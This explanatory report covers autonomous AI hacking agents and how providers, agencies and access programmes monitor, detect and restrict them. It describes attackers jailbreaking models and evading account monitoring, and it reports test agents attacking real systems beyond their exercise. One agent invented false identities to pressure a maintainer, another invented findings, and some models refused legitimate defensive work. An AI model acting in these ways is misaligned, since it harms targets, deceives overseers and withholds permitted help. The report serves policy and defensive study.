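# Governing autonomous AI attack tools: monitoring, detection and regulation

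## What are autonomous AI attack tools, and who is in a position to stop them?

An autonomous AI attack tool is an AI agent that plans and carries out steps of a computer intrusion with little or no human direction. Hackers have automated parts of their work for decades, with scanners that search for known flaws and worms that copy themselves between machines. In 2025 and 2026 they began to hand over decisions to AI as well, such as which flaw to try, what to do when it fails, and where to go once inside. In early December 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a guide to defending against such tools. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, noted similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany. The means of control range from criminal law to companies monitoring how customers use their models.

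### The parts of an attack tool

The core of an autonomous AI attack tool is a large language model, a program that developers train on huge amounts of text and that answers text with text. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. To act on a network, a model needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and memory and runs the commands it writes. An agent is a model running in a loop inside a harness. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes how the model makes a plan, picks a tool such as a web browser or a code interpreter, uses it, reads the result and decides on the next step. An agent can take dozens of actions in a row this way without human input.

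The developer is the company that trains the model. The provider runs it, on its own or rented computers, and sells access. OpenAI and Anthropic are both developers and providers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers produced by training, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model without the developer seeing how they use it.

### An intrusion from start to finish

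An intrusion usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker maps what the target exposes to the internet. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, describes an example. The notice uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because an executive order requires the term, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The attackers' machines held scripts that searched public certificate records for subdomains, probed login pages and tested APIs, the interfaces through which programs communicate. An ordinary scanning script does much of this too, but a person has to read its findings, whereas an agent reads them itself and picks a way in.

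The agent next tries to gain initial access. It may exploit a software flaw, perhaps a zero-day, which the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not patched, or it may target passwords. The FBI found tools for password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords against many accounts. When a request fails, an agent can read the error message, change the request and try again at once. The FBI treats such rapid modification as a mark of an AI-driven attack.

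Once inside, the intruder looks for more powerful accounts and moves from machine to machine. Agents use credentials as soon as they find them, and they combine several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control. Many blend into normal traffic by taking over service accounts and access tokens, which programs use to log in to one another, instead of planting malicious software. The last stage is exfiltration, which means copying data out of the network. In a study of how to detect such agents, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect that an agent could sort through files on the victim's own machines and send out only the valuable ones, which would leave less traffic to detect.

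The same study explains why a worm is easier to stop than an agent that adapts at each step. Every copy of a worm behaves the same way, so one patch or shared signature can neutralise all of them, whereas the agent may behave differently at every target. LAMEHUG, a program that Russian state hackers used against Ukrainian targets in 2025, is an early example of the move away from prewritten commands. It got its commands from a language model while it was running.

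According to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the tools change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the techniques attackers use or the flaws they target. The UK's cyber agency titled its own alert "Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster". Some of the attacks also leave obvious traces. Among other signs, the FBI tells defenders to look for the word "artex", the name of one such tool, in file names and in the label that a program sends to identify itself to a website.

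### Why permission is so hard to see

ARTEX began as a tool for penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Testers and attackers go through the same stages, often with the same software. The difference is that testers have the owner's permission, which doesn't show in the network traffic or in the request to the model.

According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News, ARTEX was released as open-source software in July 2026 and attackers were abusing it within weeks. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and the count cannot distinguish these from panels run by criminals.

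Attackers exploit the ambiguity by labelling their traffic with terms such as "authorized" and "security-scan", according to the FBI. Defenders also have good reasons to use the same abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent two weeks running several of them against a staging copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. The FBI advises organisations to run automated attack tests on their networks before attackers do.

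A provider that blocks everything resembling an attack also blocks people repairing their own systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned customers that the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model could slow or stop legitimate security work, and sometimes tasks with no obvious connection to security. Lawmakers have much the same problem. Banning the tool would also take it from defenders, while banning only unauthorised use gives the authorities little to act on until somebody has tried to break in.

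### What the agents can do

AISI's tests are the best public series of measurements. They mainly use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses placed in them. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and another simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI reported that, with the same computing budget, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in August 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 in February 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did the same. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished the corporate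 range in 3 of 10.

AISI also measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that the length models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and their scores on the longest tasks were so close to perfect that the test could no longer measure the models' abilities properly.

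These ranges are easier than a real target. They are small, the agent starts with a foothold inside, and AISI notes that they lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off an alarm. The results therefore don't show how well the same models would do against a company that is monitoring for attacks.

Newer evidence partly closes that gap. In June 2026 *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark that includes defences on individual machines, found that agents altered their attack code to get past those defences, though the agents completed only part of the tasks. On 1 September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it has placed at that level. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. It also went from an ordinary account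 to full control of a hardened operating system. The security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on current off-the-shelf software with no planted flaws and reported success rates of 63% on easy tasks and 30% on medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results make it hard to argue that well-built software is enough to stop such models, but they are weaker evidence of how the models would fare against a security team that notices an intrusion partway through and reacts.

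AISI's information is also incomplete because Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### How many real attacks there are

Nobody has published a reliable count of the attacks. The FBI says the campaigns date back to at least October 2026 and span several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, but it names no victims and gives no total. CISA says it has responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected.

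Japan counts reports of personal data leaks through unauthorised access, a broader category than attacks by autonomous AI tools. The Personal Information Protection Commission's table, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, shows 166 reports in April 2026, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily average rose from about ten in September to more than fifty in October. The total since April, 2,094, already exceeds the 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

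The commission's table does not mention AI, so it cannot show how much of the increase is the work of agents. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools but gives no figure. The table also counts reports, not break-ins. When a contractor loses its clients' data, contractor and client may both report the incident, so a single breach at a large supplier could produce many entries. But the figures also leave out finance and telecommunications. Reports jumped fivefold in a few weeks, while the FBI and CISA were seeing agents in use elsewhere, which is strong but only circumstantial evidence that agents contributed.

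### Who can see an attack, and who can act

Five parties are in a position to do something, and each sees a different part of the attack.

| Party | What it sees | What it usually cannot see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's behaviour in training and tests | Any use of an open-weight model after publication | Train the model to refuse, delay or withhold release |
| Provider | Requests, outputs and customer accounts | Whether the target gave permission; steps run on other companies' models | Block requests, close accounts, halt a running task |
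| Cloud host | Who rents which machines, and their network traffic | What the computation is for | Shut the machines down |
| Attacked network | Logins, commands and traffic on its own systems | Which model, and which person, is behind them | Cut off accounts, isolate machines, patch |
| State | Victims' reports, intelligence, evidence it can compel | Attacks that nobody notices or reports | Warn, regulate, prosecute, seize equipment |

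The safeguards that developers and providers use don't stop every attack. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one in twelve still got past the model, so OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring. A provider may also see only part of an attack when the attacker splits the work between companies' models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a compromise of Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attacker used both OpenAI's models and Claude, so neither company could see the whole operation.

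Victims have little time to respond, so the FBI now recommends automatically revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, with human review afterwards. In the same notice, the FBI lists about a hundred internet addresses that attackers have used, but warns that each should be checked before it is blocked, because cloud companies reassign addresses and the current owner may be innocent.

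Mittelsteadt and colleagues group the possible measures under four aims. Delaying means slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities, which is mostly a matter for developers and providers. Defending means hardening the targets. Detecting means identifying the activity of attacking agents, and disrupting means making them harder to operate and putting them out of action. They argue for putting detection first, because nobody can deal with an intrusion or take down the machines behind it without finding it. CISA's list of actions starts instead with exposing fewer systems to the internet, patching promptly and strengthening logins. Those steps work whether or not anyone learns that the intruder was an agent. Disruption, by contrast, depends almost entirely on detection, often by somebody other than the victim.

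### Three situations

Who can stop an attack depends largely on who is running the model. When a spy uses a hosted model, the instructions pass through the provider's computers. The provider can read them and cut off the account if it can tell them from a security tester's. In September 2025, Anthropic caught a group it believes to be Chinese state hackers, which it labelled GTG-1002, using its Claude Code agent against about thirty organisations.

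When a criminal runs an open-weight model on private machines, no model provider is in a position to stop the attack. A cloud host may be if the criminal rents the hardware; otherwise only the victim and the state are. Open-weight models are less capable than the newest closed models, but the gap is shrinking. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Counted from April 2026, a lag of four to seven months would bring open-weight models to the level of Mythos Preview between August and November, although AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether they will repeat that particular jump.

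In the third situation, nobody intends an attack. A developer or outside tester sets an agent a hacking exercise and the agent goes after real systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case from July 2026, when the institute ran one challenge 122 times with internet access on and the providers' misuse filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented false identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its security team noticed only because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and had stopped every run within an hour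 of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Instructions can help prevent this, though they would not stop a spy or a criminal. AISI later gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a fully simulated environment. According to OpenAI, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly prohibited it. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected the model's behaviour.

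## How do AI companies detect hacking by their own customers?

Because a hosted model runs on the provider's computers, the provider can sometimes read an attacker's instructions before anything reaches the target. But there is far too much traffic for people to read, and nearly all of it is harmless, so software sorts it first and investigators look at the small remainder.

### From a flagged request to a banned account

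AI companies start by screening individual requests with a misuse classifier, which analyzes a request or the model's output and estimates how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category. Some classifiers analyze the text, while others, known as probes or activation classifiers, analyze the numbers inside the model as it produces an answer. OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6.

When a classifier finds clearly forbidden activity, the provider can block the request immediately. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic does this on its most capable models for activity such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. For riskier work that both attackers and defenders do, it uses a vetting programme for security professionals.

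One flagged request is seldom conclusive, so providers also count how many each customer accumulates. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for developers who build on its models, explains that the company may suspend a customer's access to the model if suspicious activity in their traffic passes an undisclosed threshold. Further requests then return an error. Many customers are companies with thousands of users, so OpenAI asks them to attach a separate identifier to each user. This lets it cut off one person, after human review and warnings, but if there are no identifiers it may suspend the whole organisation. Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal before the seven-day suspension ends.

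AI companies then analyse whole sessions and accounts. Scanning a network, testing a password and summarising a database are all routine tasks, and a classifier that checks them one at a time is unlikely to flag them. Together, they look like a break-in if they are carried out in sequence against an organisation with no link to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives other examples of behaviour that only this broader analysis reveals, such as a user repeatedly probing the safeguards or a group coordinating several accounts. For accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of security requests, and the monitoring software examines more context.

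Human investigators then try to establish who is behind an account and which other accounts belong to the same operation. Some of the best evidence comes from outside the company. In one case, described in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the company linked accounts that were developing malware to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel. In another, OpenAI (2025) found that a cluster of accounts overlapped with hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity already tracked. Phishing messages had reportedly come from the email address behind one ChatGPT account.

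Anthropic's investigators score each malicious account from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depend on the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 on how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 on the actual or potential damage. The company then bans the account, warns the victims and the authorities where it sees fit, and uses what the investigators learned to update the classifiers.

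Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, which is work done before an attack. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement, meaning moving from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique was as useful for identifying dangerous users. This is a problem for providers, because a customer who uses lateral movement is already inside somebody's network. The number of techniques an account used was a poor indicator of how dangerous it was. Anthropic is therefore building signals to detect agents that carry out many steps on their own.

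### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are so rare among ordinary requests that even a very accurate classifier's flags are usually wrong. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the legitimate ones. It would flag 95 sessions correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right.

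A second check could then look at the whole account and, hypothetically, keep 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones.

| Stage (all figures assumed) | Malicious sessions flagged | Legitimate sessions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on single sessions | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the account-level check | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

If an investigator needs half an hour per flag, the first list takes about 5,000 hours to review and the second about 93. But the second check discards nine or ten real attacks that the first caught.

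Catching more attacks barely reduces the proportion of flags that are false alarms. A classifier that caught all 100 malicious sessions would still be right in only 1% of the cases it flagged, whereas one that raised a tenth as many false alarms would be right in about 9%. The second check works this well only if it uses information the first lacked, such as the account's history. If both react to the same thing, such as hacking vocabulary, the second will also flag most of the security testers whom the first wrongly flagged.

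False alarms also fall unevenly on customers. If 50,000 of the 10 million sessions were legitimate security work and produced nearly all the false flags, the classifier would wrongly flag one in five of those sessions and almost none of the others. OpenAI expects its checks to affect only a small portion of traffic, but that portion could include a large share of penetration testers' work.

AI companies have good reason to match their response to the strength of the evidence. Wrongly blocking a request barely affects a customer, but wrongly closing an account may halt a business, so it makes sense for a person to review the case before a ban. However, an agent can do a great deal during that review.

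### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-documented case of a provider catching an agent during an attack is the GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

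The attackers had built a harness around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and connected it to ordinary open-source penetration-testing tools. Claude split the attack into tasks and passed them to other copies of itself. The attackers posed as employees of security firms carrying out defensive tests, and each task looked legitimate on its own.

A campaign began when a person entered a target. Claude then mapped the networks of several targets in parallel. In one example, it scanned a target, found a flaw that could make the victim's server send requests on the attacker's behalf, and wrote and tested code to exploit it. An operator reviewed the findings and approved the break-in. Claude then broke in and started to explore the internal network. Claude's work took one to four hours, and the operator's took two to ten minutes.

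In a second example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, extracted password hashes (scrambled versions of the passwords), created an account the attackers could use to return, and sorted the downloaded data by its value to an intelligence service. This took Claude two to six hours, and an operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the result and deciding what to take. Throughout the campaign, Claude kept written records of its findings so that operators could resume work or pass it on. Anthropic sees signs that the operators handed some of their access to other teams.

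Anthropic estimates that the agent carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. This roughly fits the two examples, in which the operator accounted for at most about 14% of the time. People still made the decisions that mattered most to them. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go deeper, and decided which data to remove. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, far faster than anyone could type them.

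Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it claimed to have found, and Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic noticed the operation because the activity went on for so long. It does not explain which signal raised the alarm or how long the attackers had already been active, but says their cover story held long enough for them to launch the campaign. Over the next ten days, its investigators used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data and work out the extent of the operation. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping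 a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Monitoring cut the campaign short, but only after the first break-ins.

### Doubts about the account

Security researchers criticised Anthropic's report when it came out in November 2025, mainly because it contained no technical indicators, such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, that other organisations could look for in their own records. Without them, a company that suspected it was a target could not check, and outside experts could not confirm the story. Anthropic also did not name the victims.

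Later references to the campaign add less confirmation of Anthropic's report than they seem to. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, has an entry on the campaign, but nearly every line cites that report. MITRE is also more cautious about who was responsible, describing an actor with a "likely China nexus", while Anthropic describes a state-sponsored group.

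The 80 to 90% figure deserves caution too. Anthropic derived it from the operation's pace, request volume and patterns of activity, but does not define the unit of work it counted. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so its records would not include any hours the operators spent on their own machines checking the agent's invented findings. The figure is therefore more convincing as an estimate of the agent's share of the observed work than of the whole operation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, since the same report recommends AI to defenders.

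The central claim remains plausible. A provider can measure request rates directly, and Guru and colleagues have since described one intrusion in more detail. The agent collected access keys, used them to move through the victim's cloud systems, and compressed tens of thousands of internal records for removal, while a person directed the final download. This evidence still comes from Anthropic, but the agent-driven attacks that the FBI and CISA reported in 2026 give independent reason to think that such operations are possible.

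### What the companies have caught since

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Unlike the GTG-1002 report, it includes technical indicators for several of these operations. By then, criminals and lone activists were also using the method that a suspected state group had used in late 2025.

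In one case, Russian-speaking spies had targets that included Ukrainian and other European government bodies and makers of drone parts. They used AI agents to check whether security products detected their malware and to rebuild it if so. In another, a group in Changsha, China, that included two undergraduates continuously searched for flaws in security products and network equipment. One of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14.

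The criminal cases show how little time a provider has. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. In another attack, they took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all the work.

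Misuse sometimes lasted much longer than that. The affiliates used one stolen API key, the credential a program uses to log in to a provider, for roughly three weeks. The activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Stolen keys undermine account-level monitoring because the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer with an innocent history. Anthropic does not explain whether its own monitoring ended the use of these keys. A provider that takes weeks to spot an intruder can protect only later victims.

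OpenAI has published less that allows a comparison. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) included the phishing and malware cases described above, in which people used ChatGPT mainly as an assistant for writing code and messages. Its more recent threat reports deal with propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns on social media, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. Neither describes a computer intrusion. It is unclear from these reports whether OpenAI's customers attempt fewer break-ins, OpenAI catches fewer of them, or it publishes less about them.

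### What the reports leave unknown

A study of banned accounts cannot show what share of attackers a company misses, because it doesn't include the attackers who were missed. The published cases are also not a random sample of the attackers who were caught. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it has found, and Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because enough was known about each one to classify the techniques used.

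This makes trends hard to interpret. In the sample of 832, the share of users with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues accept that part of the rise may come from Anthropic getting better at finding dangerous ones. The scores also rely partly on Anthropic's own classifiers, so they are not an independent test of those classifiers.

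The September report also leaves unclear why Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic points out that these models have extra safeguards, which may well be the reason. But attackers may also have preferred models with fewer restrictions, or some may have gone undetected.

Monitoring seems to miss some misuse. Anthropic learned from outside researchers about a Russian propaganda operation that used Claude to produce material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. An operation can also hide its size by spreading over many accounts. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that people affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train Alibaba's models on them. This was not hacking, but it shows how many accounts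 one determined customer can open.

When attackers split their work among several providers, as in the Mexican case, investigators get "just a glimpse" of what is going on, OpenAI's Nimmo told reporters (Axios, *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*, 2025).

A provider could estimate its miss rate in two ways. It could have testers run mock attacks through ordinary accounts and count how many its systems catch, though this covers only the attacks the testers think of. Or it could start from known break-ins and search its records for the accounts responsible. The provider would need to have kept those records, and it would need evidence from victims, who seldom know which model the intruder used.

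### Privacy and the provider's records

Many businesses do not want providers to keep records of their requests, which can contain patient data, financial records or details of unreleased products. Some have contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider deletes prompts and answers once it has processed a request. A classifier can still check each request as it comes in, but the provider cannot compare it with earlier ones, and investigators cannot read it later.

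In June 2026 Anthropic decided that its most capable models were too risky to run without keeping records of their use, so it required all prompts and answers to be retained for 30 days when it launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, an analysis by the research and consulting firm Forrester, warned businesses that the rule overrode the zero-retention agreements they had already negotiated and that they could not opt out. Anthropic responded to the privacy concern by saying it would not train new models on the data. It deletes the records automatically after 30 days, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. The rule changed nothing for people with ordinary consumer subscriptions, whose conversations the company already stored.

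In August, OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The records stay on computers that the customer controls. In another version, still under development at the time, OpenAI's computers store the records encrypted, and the customer holds the keys. When the software detects possible misuse, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity, and uses that to decide whether to act. A customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant records. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers.

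The system has since become one of OpenAI's standard options for businesses, though OpenAI reserves the right to exclude particular models from zero retention.

Anthropic relaxed its data retention rule in September, less than three months after introducing it. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to objections from business customers. The headline goes somewhat further than Anthropic's help page, which offers zero retention on Fable to organisations the company has told are eligible. The rule still applies to other organisations.

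OpenAI's design answers much of the privacy objection, but it makes it harder to warn victims. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic could read what the agent had done, work out which organisations it had attacked, and warn them. With only the type and severity of an alert, OpenAI could suspend the account but would not know whom to warn. The customer would have good reason to share its records if a thief had been using its key, but not if it was running the attack itself. OpenAI limits the danger by offering zero retention only to customers it has approved, so the protection of potential victims depends partly on how well it vets them.

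## Who should have access to models that can hack?

Because attackers and security testers send a model much the same requests, providers have begun to judge the user as well as the request. They check each user's identity and work, and give approved users abilities that they withhold from everyone else. These checks give the provider somebody to hold responsible, but they don't prove that the owner of a particular target has agreed to a test.

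A provider can unlock the extra abilities by switching off misuse classifiers for an approved account or by offering a separate version of the model that refuses less. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. It put Fable, which has strong safeguards, on general sale and limited Mythos, which has fewer, to organisations it had selected.

### Project Glasswing

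Anthropic first used this approach on a large scale on 7 April 2026, when it gave a group of organisations, but not the public, access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and allowed an attacker to crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, where automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would misuse them, and wanted the makers of important software to find the flaws first.

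The launch partners were the cloud companies Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; and Cisco, Apple, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in model usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

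On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations whose code would cause a catastrophe if attackers compromised it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

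### What applicants must show

Anthropic picked Glasswing's members itself, but most security workers need a programme they can apply to. OpenAI started one, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, it began with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers in October and moved Glasswing's members into the highest.

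| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | What applicants must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | Identity, intended use, legal undertakings |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Developing exploits and testing security with specially trained models | The same, plus authorised work that requires these models |
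| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Identity, a description of the work, basic account security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration tests and exploit development | A professional record, background checks, stricter security |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Authority to test such systems, and a review involving the US government |

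Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets an established testing firm qualify for the middle tier with one recognised credential, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or redacted sample of its work.

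Both companies also check how well applicants protect their accounts, since anyone who stole an approved user's key would gain the same abilities. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September. Anthropic requires its testing firms to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December its lowest tier will no longer accept long-lived keys.

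Approved users still have to follow rules. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. In its contract terms, OpenAI bars customers from sharing or selling their access, requires them to report suspected misuse immediately, and reserves the right to suspend them without a refund.

The companies also want records to check whether approved users do what they said they would. Anthropic requires data retention throughout its programme, except for some organisations that already had an exemption. The default retention period for its newest restricted model is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's approval does not include zero data retention, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber*.

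Vetting customers and keeping records will not stop every attack. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says the checks are not expected to prevent all misuse. An honest customer can also lose control of an agent, so OpenAI recommends running security work in isolated environments and reviewing an agent's actions before they take effect.

The access tier greatly affects how much of the riskiest work a model completes. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol with its ordinary safeguards completed 1.5% of them. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the model, but this raised the figure only to 2.0% because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers through Daybreak Red, completed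 95.0%. The test does not cover everyday defensive work, where Blue may help much more.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By early June, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have combined these flaws to break through one of Chrome's protective barriers. The researchers reported them to Google, which issued a fix. They also found, in the core of a popular operating system, more than 400 flaws that could give an intruder greater powers, and in August they were still working with outside developers to fix them.

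These figures come from the companies themselves and mostly measure how many flaws were found. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that a defender has found but nobody has patched. Anthropic accepts that the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching flaws, and says many partners also use Mythos Preview to write patches.

Some of the repair work doesn't need a restricted model. Claude Security, which scans code and suggests fixes, ran at the time on Opus 4.8, a model anyone could buy. CyberScoop reported that users had patched more than 2,100 flaws with it in three weeks. At that rate, 10,000 flaws would take about 14 weeks, although the two figures come from different groups of users and the flaws may differ in difficulty. OpenAI's specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, isn't better at everything either. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but scored lower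 on a test of finding flaws and writing reports about them, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports.

The evidence that early access helps is strongest for software makers who can act on what they find. Evidence of how many attacks it has prevented is much weaker, because that number depends on which flaws attackers would otherwise have discovered and used.

### When a model refuses to help a defender

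Blocking by default hinders people outside these programmes, and sometimes those inside them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. Saunders reports in *AIPolitics 25* that when Anthropic released Fable in June, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's security research team complained that it refused even to read a blog post on a subject close to cybersecurity.

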